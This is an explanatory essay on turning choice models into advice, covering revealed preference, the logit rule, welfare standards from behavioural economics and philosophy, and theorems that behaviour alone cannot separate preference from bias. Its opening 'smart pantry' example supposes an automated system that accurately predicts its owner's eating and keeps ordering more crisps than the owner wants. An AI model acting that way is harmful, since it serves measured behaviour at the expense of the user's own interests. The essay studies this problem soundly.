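# From predicting human choices to advising on them: separating preferences from biases

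## Why a good prediction is not yet advice

A choice model gives the probability of each choice a person might make in a given situation. Shops, streaming services and social media companies use such models to decide what to show people, and economists and psychologists use them to study how people decide. Advice is about what a person should choose. A record of behaviour partly reflects this, but it also reflects the person's mistakes, their habits and the way the options were laid out. Researchers in welfare economics, the psychology of judgment, philosophy and machine learning have tried to separate these influences.

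*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The milk never runs out, and the pantry occasionally orders a sample of an unfamiliar food that the owner turns out to like. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and had coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the crisps disappear quickly, the pantry starts ordering large bags, and then more of them. The maker's only aim is an appliance that people enjoy for years, and the pantry correctly forecasts what its owner will eat, yet the owner ends up eating far more crisps than they want to.

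Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, meaning a task whose goal concerns a mental state that the behavioural data do not measure directly. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's crew needs the physics of sound in water to turn the return times of echoes into distances. Collecting more echoes does not replace the physics, and collecting more records of eating improves the forecast of eating without showing how far eating reflects wanting. The pantry example makes the difference between eating and wanting easier to see than it would be in practice, because the story tells the reader what the owner regrets. A real pantry would record only the empty bags, which would be the same if the owner had eaten the Doritos contentedly.

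### The terms

A policy is the rule that specifies what a person would do in every situation. A perfect choice model would reproduce this policy. A preference is what the person wants, in the sense that should guide advice. Economists express preferences numerically as a utility function, and machine learning researchers call it a reward function. The planner is the process, including its flaws, that turns what a person wants into what they do. The pantry owner's planner includes a weakness for whatever is within reach.

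A planner can be flawed through random error or bias. Random error is variation in choice that follows no pattern and averages out over repeated choices. A bias is a systematic influence on choice that is irrelevant, by the chosen standard, to what the person should do. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with baseball. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the pitches that umpires call as strikes fill an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the rectangle. An algorithm trained on enough of those calls would reproduce the oval precisely, because averaging removes the umpires' random errors but keeps the distortion they share. We can call the oval a bias only because there is a rulebook to compare it with, and no such rulebook exists for what a person should eat.

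Many suspected biases involve a frame, which is a feature of how or when a choice reaches the person that does not change the options themselves. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, describe workers who save more for retirement when the contributions come out of future raises, and less when they come out of present pay. An algorithm trained on the first group would infer that people prefer to save a lot, and one trained on the second that they prefer to save little. (The case is not quite pure, since a deduction from a future raise also starts later.)

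### Revealed preference

When a person chooses one option over another, both algorithms infer that the person prefers the chosen option. Economists call this revealed preference, and Kleinberg and colleagues trace an early statement of it to Paul Samuelson in 1938. The method is attractive because choices are observable and plentiful, and because it excludes the observer's own opinions about how people should live.

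Morewedge and colleagues object that revealed preferences can differ from what they call normative preferences, the ones a user would hold rationally. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards the users spent 22 percent less time on the site than before, and they reported greater well-being. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the earlier use was habit. A defender of revealed preference could answer that the users had learned what life without Facebook was like, and that their later behaviour reveals their preferences as well as the earlier behaviour did. That reply seems fair, but it leaves the defender with two conflicting sets of preferences for the same person, and no rule for choosing between them except to trust the later one.

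### The logit rule

People also vary from one day to the next when nothing obvious has changed, so revealed preference needs a version that tolerates variation. The usual one is the logit rule, which machine learning researchers know as the Boltzmann or softmax rule. It makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its utility. With two options, a and b:

P(a) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

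Dividing P(a) by P(b) cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

ln(P(a) / P(b)) = u(a) − u(b)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a over b, so an analyst who knows how often a person picks each option can calculate the difference in utility. Equal utilities give a 50 percent chance of either option, a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent for the better one, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent. One way to derive the rule is to assume that the person adds a random shock to each utility and takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and have a type I extreme value distribution, the result is exactly the logit rule.

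Psychologists often multiply the utilities by a number called the inverse temperature, β. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simple learning model. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the option with higher utility. Such choices reveal only the product of β and the utility difference, so a mild preference that someone acts on reliably looks the same as a strong preference that they act on carelessly. The worked numbers below follow the convention of setting β to 1.

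If we treat the logit rule as a theory of the planner, the only flaw it allows is random error. The most probable option is always the one with the highest utility, so the advice we can derive from the rule is to always do what one already does most often. That advice would correct an occasional slip, but we could never use it to advise the pantry's owner to go back to small bags.

### The easy goal inference problem

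Working out what a person wants from what they do is hard even with complete data and unlimited computing power. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), illustrates this with a thought experiment. An analyst has unlimited computation and a lookup table of a person's entire policy, which lists what they would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst must then "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants." Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because every practical version is harder, and he regards it as wide open.

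A table listing what a person does in every situation predicts that person perfectly. But if an adviser recommends the action listed for the person's situation, the advice changes nothing, because the person was going to do that anyway. To improve on the person's choices, the adviser must sometimes depart from the table, so it needs a rule about which entries are mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair." The adviser can't get this rule from predictive accuracy. Suppose one analyst thinks a pantry's owner loves Doritos, and another thinks the owner has poor self-control. If both use the same table, they predict every handful equally well, but they will stock the pantry differently.

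An automated pantry that perfectly imitated its owner's shopping would forget the milk about as often as the owner does. A pantry that never forgets the milk improves on its owner because forgetting has been treated as an error. That judgment is so uncontroversial that people make it without noticing.

Christiano grants that simple error models have worked well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they will work for tasks like designing a city or running a company, where people's departures from rationality are not random errors in pursuing a fixed goal. He suspects that modelling those departures is no easier than modelling all of human behaviour, and that progress in cognitive science might end by showing that the question has no definite answer. That last suspicion is conjecture, but the narrower claim that the table of human choices alone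 does not determine people's preferences has firmer support, because many pairings of planner and preferences have been proven to fit the same behaviour.

### How good prediction has become

Nobody has the lookup table, but choice models have moved some way towards it. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published by Binz, Akata and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, presents Centaur, the best-known attempt at a general choice model. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, trained further on written-out records of 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over choices, so lower is better.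 Centaur scored 0.44, specialised cognitive models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities for the actual choice of about 64, 57 and 56 percent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

The main criticism of Centaur concerns how it predicts choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding took four of the tasks and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction always to answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When it was given only the sequence of past choices, it still outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur exploits statistical patterns in the answers and does not understand the tasks, although its predictions did get worse under every change.

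Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of the test on 27 experiments. Removing the instructions reduced their models' advantage over chance by only about a sixth. Blanking out what participants saw and the feedback they got pushed the models below chance. So past choices alone do not seem to explain the accuracy in general. This evidence about Centaur is indirect, because Oh and Gobet tested smaller models that they had trained on the same data. Some of those models have under a billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, but match its accuracy on new participants.

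Two other weaknesses probably matter more to someone who wants to give advice. First, advice goes to individuals, who are hard for every model to predict. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that Centaur ranked second of 20 models at reproducing the spread of answers in a population but eighteenth at predicting particular people. Even the best of the 20, given all of a person's other answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire, predicted the missing answer correctly 49 percent of the time. Second, an adviser needs to know what happens after a person changes course, when their past choices are no longer a guide. Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play by itself a game with two slot machines whose payoff rates swapped after 50 rounds. People switch machines after a few losses, but in some runs Centaur never switched.

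Better models may well fix both problems. They would then be closer to Christiano's table, but the easy goal inference problem would still be unsolved.

### What an estimated utility function licenses

Some choice models include a utility function, which seems to supply what advice needs beyond prediction. The most ambitious recent example is Aguiar (2026), *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*. Its data come from 1,000 American adults who each filled in 26 multiple price lists. Each list is a screen with rows of paired options, such as a certain sum and a lottery, and the participant marks the row where they would switch from one side to the other. The lists cover eight domains, including risk, delay, losses and sharing money with others.

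Aguiar hid each answer in turn and had TabFM, a Google model for data in tables, predict it from the same person's other answers and the records of 100 other participants. TabFM came within two rows of the true switching point 71 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for guessing the population median. This advantage disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible answers between people, so it came from each person's own pattern of choices. Aguiar then replaced TabFM's last stage with a single utility function for all people and domains, plus a logit random component. This much simpler model still came within two rows 66 percent of the time. It was that close 63 percent of the time in a domain not used to fit the utility function, although TabFM still received examples from that domain.

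That is good evidence that a common rule links people's choices about quite different things. Whether it is also evidence about what they should choose depends on how the utility function works. For each person and screen, the model computes a number μ between 0 and 1. The utility of a response is minus the distance between μ and the share of rows on which that response takes the first option. On a screen with ten rows and μ = 0.6, taking the first option on six rows has utility 0, on five or seven rows −0.1, and on no rows −0.6. Six rows is both the best response by this measure and the one the model predicts. The two always match because utility is defined to peak at the prediction. Aguiar calls μ the person's "ideal" response, but the model that computes it was fitted to what people chose, and nobody asked the participants whether they would stand by it.

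Maximising this function therefore removes only random error. On some of the price lists, participants state what they would accept to give something up, and on others what they would pay to get it. People often name a higher price as sellers than as buyers. A model that predicts both prices correctly also assigns the highest utility to both, which leaves open whether the gap between them is a mistake. Aguiar grants in an appendix that the learned representation "may encode attention, cognition, framing, or preference", and confines the welfare ranking to responses on the screens people saw. Extending it to new menus would require the representation to stay stable when the options change. The sizes of the utilities also carry little information, because Aguiar fixed their scale at 1 instead of estimating it. The function therefore provides a forecast, and it provides a ranking only for those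 who already accept that a person's central tendency is what they want.

### Two hundred lunches

In an invented example, a person has lunch at the same canteen on 200 working days and always chooses between a salad and a burger, at the same price and hour. They order a day ahead on 100 of the days and at the counter on the other 100.

| When the person orders | Salad | Burger | Log-odds for salad |
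|---|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | 80 | 20 | ln(80/20) = +1.386 |
| At the counter | 30 | 70 | ln(30/70) = −0.847 |

Chance does not explain the gap of 50 percentage points, which has a standard error of about 6 points if the days are independent. A choice model that takes the time of ordering as an input will predict both rates well. But if we use the logit rule to infer values from its predictions, salad is worth 1.386 more than a burger on one day and 0.847 less on another, even though the dishes are the same.

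Pooling the days makes the recommendation depend on how often the person orders ahead, which is poor evidence of which lunch they want. The pooled data contain 110 salads in 200 lunches, which gives log-odds of +0.201 and a weak recommendation of salad. If the person had ordered ahead on only 50 days and at the counter on 150, with the same habits in each frame, the total would be 85 salads in 200 and the recommendation would flip to the burger.

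The 200 lunches fit three accounts equally well. The order placed a day ahead may express a considered view of what to eat, which the smell of the grill overrides at the counter. In that case, the person should have salad on the counter days too. Or the early order may be a resolution made on a full stomach by someone who won't know how hungry they are until they reach the counter. In that case, the early salads are the mistake. Or what the person wants may really change overnight, in which case nobody should advise them to do anything differently.

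## Choosing the standard that the advice must meet

The three accounts of the 200 lunches differ on which orders were mistakes, and an order can be a mistake only by some standard. A welfare standard determines which preferences, choices or outcomes count when we judge whether advice is good. An adviser has to choose one before removing any bias, because there are always at least two ways to make inconsistent choices consistent.

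*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which one group of students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. A second group received the mug first and then said at which of the same sums they would sell it back. Everyone would leave with either a mug or some money, yet the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from these results whether the sellers asked too much or the choosers valued the mug too little.

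Mistakes are easier to agree on when the options have an objective ranking. Infante and colleagues grant that households often buy energy on a more expensive tariff than they need to, and that this can reasonably be called an error, since people prefer to pay less for the same thing. Prices provide the ranking there, much as the rulebook did for the baseball umpires, but there is no such ranking for mugs or lunches.

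### Deferring to what people choose

The simplest standard treats whatever a person chooses as good for them. Economists call this consumer sovereignty. In the lunch example, the adviser would need only the record of orders. It would recommend salad when the person orders a day ahead and a burger when they order at the counter, which is what they mostly do already.

We might defer in this way for more than one reason. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, distinguishes the theory that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for them from the more liberal view that we should respect people's autonomy or doubt our ability to know what is good for others. Someone who holds the liberal view can believe that the burgers were a mistake and still say nothing. That reason for deferring seems much weaker once the diner has asked for advice.

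### Asking a better-informed self

Consumer sovereignty also doesn't account for people who choose based on false information. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), therefore distinguished manifest preferences, which a person's behaviour reveals, from true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. To apply this to the diner, we would need to know what they would order if they could foresee how hungry they would be at noon, how each meal would make them feel that afternoon, and how eating it for years would affect their health.

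People seem to be bad at the first of these. Infante and colleagues cite a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever the time of delivery. Being full may likewise affect what people order for tomorrow, so Harsanyi's standard does not automatically favour the early salads.

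In two 1986 papers, *Facts and Values* and *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual, uninformed self to want, rather than what the informed version would want for themselves. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Philosophers call this informed counterpart an ideal adviser.

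Thoma raises a difficulty for simpler theories. Someone who already knew everything in print might not want to read, but we can't infer from this whether the rest of us should. Railton's change avoids the difficulty because an ideal adviser can recommend a book without wanting to read it.

Two other objections are harder to answer. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that an adviser who compares whole lives must know what each is like from the inside, and that one mind may be unable to hold all that knowledge. For example, someone who has lived in a large city can't find out what village life is like for a person who has known nothing else. We could imagine the adviser living each life separately, with amnesia in between, and recovering all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that anyone who remembered so many lives at once would have a stable opinion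 about them. He also worried that such an adviser might see our limited lives as we see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objects that the fully informed version of a person might be someone whose opinions the actual person has no reason to follow. What people notice and care about depends on their character, and becoming fully informed would change it.

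One reply is to give the adviser only the information that bears on the decision. The diner does not need to have lived as a villager to choose between a salad and a burger; experiencing the afternoons after each meal for a few weeks would probably be enough. This mostly answers Sobel's objection for lunch, but not for choosing a career. Rosati's own later proposal, in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), is roughly that the ideal conditions must be ones the actual person would accept as good conditions for judging. This makes the adviser's authority depend on what the person being advised would accept, but it works only if that person would accept the same conditions from one day to the next.

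### Measuring how the choice turns out

An adviser could also ignore choices, real or imagined, and ask how people feel afterwards. Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin developed this standard in *Back to Bentham?* (1997) and called it experienced utility, the pleasure and pain of each moment added up over time. To apply it to the lunches, we would need the diner to report how they felt several times between noon and evening. We would also have to assign the dishes at random for a few weeks, because the diner might otherwise choose the burger on hungrier days. The dish that leaves the diner feeling better could differ from the one they prefer in both frames.

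A person's memory of an experience can also disagree with the sum of its moments. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which 32 men held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while it warmed by about one degree. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 chose the longer one, which contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more but ended less painfully. Whether an adviser would tell these men that they chose wrongly depends on whether the adviser judges an experience by the sum of its moments or by the memory of it.

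Infante and colleagues add that reports of happiness also depend on context. People judging their satisfaction with life give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. So the diner's ratings might well vary with the questionnaire, although questions about the present moment are probably less affected than questions about life as a whole.

### Counting opportunities

The economist Robert Sugden proposes a standard that does not depend on hidden preferences or a measure of happiness. Under his opportunity criterion, as Thoma summarises it, people are better off whenever they keep all their existing options and gain at least one more. Sugden treats people as responsible for their choices, even inconsistent ones. He addresses his recommendations to citizens, who can each see that more opportunity is in their interest, rather than to a planner acting on their behalf.

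To apply Sugden's criterion to the canteen, we need to know only what is on offer and when. The criterion supports keeping both dishes on the menu and letting people change an advance order at the counter, but it can't be used to recommend a dish. It is also hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the smart pantry's owner, who kept only a few small bags of crisps in the house to have less to choose from. Sugden could reply that the freedom to buy small bags is itself an opportunity. That seems right, but it doesn't help an owner decide whether to buy them.

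Sugden abandons the ranking of outcomes because he thinks the usual way of repairing inconsistent preferences fails. Thoma thinks he abandons it too early. She argues that a person's underlying desires can serve as the standard even when their preferences are inconsistent, as long as the adviser accepts that some pairs of options will have no ranking.

### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists keep preferences as the standard, but they treat choices that depend on irrelevant features of the situation as errors and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those errors. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who are among its best-known advocates, count as errors the decisions people would not have made with full attention, complete information,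 unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In their main example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. They argue that the director should arrange the counter to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment.

For this to work, the purified preferences must not depend on how the counter is arranged. Infante and colleagues test that assumption by asking whether the display would affect the choice of an imaginary customer, SuperReasoner. He has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. Otherwise he is exactly like Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front.

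They argue that it could. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he accepts that their position on the counter makes neither more valuable. But these facts may not determine how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is more prominent, and if his reasoning leaves the question open, he can follow that inclination without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. A critic could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, but SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking rather than find one that Joe already had.

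A real case comes from Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, who considered two choices between gambles:

| Gamble | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | – |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Savage at first preferred 1 to 2 and 4 to 3, as many people do. Expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes, rules this out. If u is the utility of an outcome, preferring 1 to 2 means

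u(0.5m) > 0.10 u(2.5m) + 0.89 u(0.5m) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(0.5m) from both sides and adding 0.89 u(0) gives

0.11 u(0.5m) + 0.89 u(0) > 0.10 u(2.5m) + 0.90 u(0)

which says that 3 is better than 4. Savage believed in the theory, so he looked for his mistake. He reduced both choices to the question of whether he would exchange a certain $0.5 million for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He found that he would not, switched from 4 to 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

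Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but they point out that Savage had only added a third inclination to the two that conflicted and used it to choose between them. He could have restored consistency just as well by keeping gamble 4 and giving up gamble 1. His story shows how someone committed to the theory can arrive at consistent preferences, but it gives no reason to think that the many people who choose 1 and 4, and see nothing wrong with it, already had those preferences.

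Purification therefore treats people as if an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, were trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Infante and colleagues find no support for this in psychology. Displays direct Joe's attention, which affects how much weight he gives to taste or health, and this is enough to explain his choices. Calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. Even theories that divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one give no reason to expect the reflective system to produce a complete ranking of options by itself.

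Infante and colleagues still accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey, and may need to fit them to a consistent model to reach a decision. They accept this as long as nobody claims that the model's preferences were latent in the patient. An adviser can do the same with the lunches, but some of the recommendation then comes from the model, not the diner.

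### Hausman's reply and the two Joes

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, denies that purification needs an inner agent who weighs everything up. He regards preferences as evidence about well-being, and as better evidence when they are free of mistakes, but he does not think that satisfying them is what makes a life go well. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from these ordinary facts that Joe prefers fruit, because health and appearance matter more to him than sweets.

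The rejoinder by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), *'On the Econ within'*, describes Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks that people can stick too slavishly to their resolutions. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at the cake, he weighs these things and chooses the cake. In front of the mirror, not hungry and looking at his waistline, he weighs the same things and regrets his choice. Yet if he had brought too little money for the cake, the Joe in the cafeteria would have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. Regret cannot show which Joe is mistaken if each would regret the other's decision. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask. Rosati's requirement that the actual person accept the conditions for judging faces the same problem.

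This is an effective answer to Hausman's inference, but it depends on details the story leaves out. A real Joe might regret the cake while still in the cafeteria, at home, and a month later, and never regret the fruit. That would be decent evidence that the cake was a mistake by his own standards. Infante and colleagues claim only that there is no general reason to expect people to have context-independent preferences, which still allows some people to have them about some things.

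### Repairing preferences without an inner agent

Thoma describes a dilemma for purification. If purified preferences are real mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgment, which is hard to believe of someone who picks gambles 1 and 4. If the preferences are hypothetical, we need some reason to think they still belong to the person.

A later defence takes the hypothetical side and relies on structural rationality, which requires a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences to fit together, whatever mental process produced them. Joe's purified preferences are then the ones he would have if we made his attitudes consistent while changing as little as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, believes that the choice is up to him, and still intends to take the cake. Replacing the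 intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit makes his attitudes consistent, without any claim about an agent hidden inside him.

But Joe could also repair them with a single change by dropping his intention to stay healthy. Defenders can break the tie with general knowledge, such as that health is usually good for people. That is sensible, but the recommendation then depends partly on a view about the good life that did not come from Joe.

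If we measure closeness by the number of lunch orders that would have to change, the nearest consistent diner always eats the dish ordered more often overall. This is the same as pooling the days, and it gives no better answer, because the result still depends on how often the person orders ahead.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that this problem is general. She grants that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but it does not follow that they ought to have a particular set of them. Someone looking for a flat may want it to be large, tasteful, near work and close to nature, without a settled view on how many extra minutes of commuting a tasteful kitchen is worth. Rationality may require them to settle on a trade-off, but neither rationality nor their existing desires need determine which one. Until they do, the question of which flat is better for them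 may have no answer.

When an economist gives a precise answer anyway, Thoma suspects that the extra precision often comes from the economist's own values, since writers on nudging tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier option. She recommends either using methods that leave some options unranked or openly adopting a standard that is partly objective. Under the second approach, an adviser could recommend salad, as long as they did not present it as simply what the diner wanted.

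### Four axioms that cannot all hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, set out formally what an adviser gives up under each approach. They define a context as a feature of the situation that influences the choice but that the theorist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. They then state four axioms, which in words are:

- **Normative individualism.** One option can be better for a person than another only if they choose it over the other in at least one context, and it must be better if they choose it in every context.
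- **Choice context-independence.** The person makes the same choices in every context.
- **Normative context-independence.** What is better for the person is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty.** In each context, what is better for the person is what they choose there.

When a person's choices are the same in every context, the first two axioms imply the others. If the person chooses an option once, they choose it in every context, so under individualism it is better in every context. Standard economics assumes this consistency, so it does not matter there which principle an economist cites for respecting choices.

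The lunches violate the second axiom. If we take the more frequent order in each frame as the choice, consumer sovereignty makes salad better a day ahead and the burger better at the counter. Normative context-independence requires the same dish to be better in both, so we have to drop one of the two axioms. Individualism doesn't settle this, because each dish is the more frequent order in one context. An adviser who keeps normative context-independence, as purification requires, still has to determine which dish is always better.

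An earlier version, *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2022), is subtitled "an impossibility result" but concludes only that it "might be impossible" to offer a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones. The weaker claim seems right. The axioms allow someone to hold consistently that the diner should always have salad, but they give no reason to prefer that to a burger every day. Oliver, who works on social policy at the London School of Economics, goes further and calls it an "error error" to assume that inconsistent choices must include a mistake, since the people who make them may not regard either choice as wrong.

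Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's latest treatment, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026), proposes a weaker form of consumer sovereignty. The theorist should defer to a choice only if the person knows about the contextual influences on it. So it matters whether the diner realises how much their order depends on when they place it. A diner who knows this and still wants the burger has a stronger claim to deference than one who has never noticed.

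### Whether there is a settled preference to find

Joe at least has definite inclinations in each situation. Many psychologists think that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. If so, even those inclinations may depend heavily on incidental details of the question. The best-known evidence is in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec.

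Fifty-five business students saw six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two wines and a box of chocolates, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random procedure determined whether the students actually bought something, and it was designed so that answering honestly was in their interest.

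Students with above-median numbers offered between 57 and 107 percent more, depending on the product, than those with below-median numbers, although the digits should have made no difference. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered $16 on average and the fifth with the highest offered $56. The students' relative values were still sensible. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the more highly rated wine above the other. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people may start from an arbitrary value and then adjust it coherently, so that their choices look as if they came from stable preferences.

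If that is right, an adviser can rely on the students' behaviour to recommend the keyboard over the trackball, but not to say whether the keyboard is worth $30 to them. But the experiment was small, with only 11 students in each fifth. A student who did not know what a trackball costs might also have taken the suggested price as a hint, despite knowing where it came from. That would be a mistake about prices and would not show that the student had no preference.

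Later experiments have given mixed results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues, in *Anchoring and cognitive ability* (2010), found the effect again, though it was weaker in people who scored higher on cognitive tests. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named the payment they would accept for listening to an unpleasant noise. The effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (2020), Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof asked a large sample of people whether they would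 sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price. The question did not shift their valuations. A meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides, *Anchoring in Economics* (2021), found a moderate effect overall.

So arbitrary numbers probably do move some valuations, but not reliably, and by less than the original figures suggest. It is therefore unlikely that people generally have no values until they are asked about them. These results are also a poor guide to the diner, who has eaten each dish about a hundred times and is not guessing the price of an unfamiliar gadget. The diner's orders seem to follow a different, fairly settled pattern in each frame. The diner is more like Joe, who has an answer in each situation and perhaps no further preference to decide between them.

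## Whether behaviour alone can separate preference from bias

At least two exact models fit the diner's 200 lunches, and they lead to opposite advice. In model A, the diner gives too little weight to anything that comes later, a tendency that economists call present bias. The burger brings pleasure P during the meal, and the salad brings a benefit H some time afterwards. The diner multiplies the value of everything still to come by a number b, which is below 1. When they order a day ahead, both dishes are still to come, so b applies to both. At the counter the burger's pleasure is immediate, so b applies only to the salad's benefit. Under the logit rule, the log-odds for salad then give two equations:

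b(H − P) = 1.386 (a day ahead)

bH − P = −0.847 (at the counter)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1 − b)P = 2.233. If b is 0.7, then P is 7.44 and H is 9.42. The salad is worth more than the burger when both count in full, so the diner should have salad every day.

In model B, the orders at the counter reflect what the diner wants, and the burger is worth 0.847 more than the salad. But colleagues can read the list of advance orders, so looking virtuous adds 2.233 to the value of ordering a salad in advance. The salad's net advantage in advance orders is then −0.847 + 2.233 = 1.386, so this model also reproduces both sets of orders exactly. If looking virtuous is irrelevant to what the diner should eat, they should have the burger every day.

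The orders do not even determine the numbers within model A, because there are two equations and three unknowns. Any b between 0 and 1 fits, with P = 2.233/(1 − b) and H = P + 1.386/b:

| b | P | H | Advantage of salad (H − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.47 | 7.24 | 2.77 |
| 0.7 | 7.44 | 9.42 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 22.33 | 23.87 | 1.54 |

Every row of the table favours salad, but by different amounts, and the differences would matter if the salad cost more. Calling b a bias is also a choice. Someone who thinks the diner is entitled to care more about the present could accept all the numbers and still recommend the burger at the counter.

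Collecting more data could rule out some explanations. If the canteen hid the list and the diner kept ordering salads in advance, the explanation about colleagues would be wrong. A defender of model B could then say that the diner likes to look virtuous to themselves. That sounds like an excuse, but it also fits the new orders, so we need to know whether enough observations would eventually rule out all but one explanation.

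### Any goal fits any behaviour

Even complete observations of behaviour would not be enough on their own to separate preference from bias, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their observer has the person's complete policy, like Christiano's lookup table, and knows fully how each action changes the situation. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner is any function from reward functions to policies. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

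The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem. Even a complete record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

The planner in this proof is absurd because hardly anyone ignores what they want when ordering lunch. To discard such planners, we need a rule for recognising them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three decompositions, which they call degenerate, that such a rule would have to exclude. To apply them to the canteen, suppose for simplicity that the diner always chooses salad when ordering ahead and always chooses a burger at the counter.

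| What the diner wants | How the diner chooses | Resulting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every lunch is worth 0 | Follows the same routine whatever they want | None, as all lunches are equally good |
| What they already order: worth 1, anything else 0 | Always takes the best option | Change nothing |
| Anything but what they order: worth 0, their usual order −1 | Always takes the worst option | Reverse every order |

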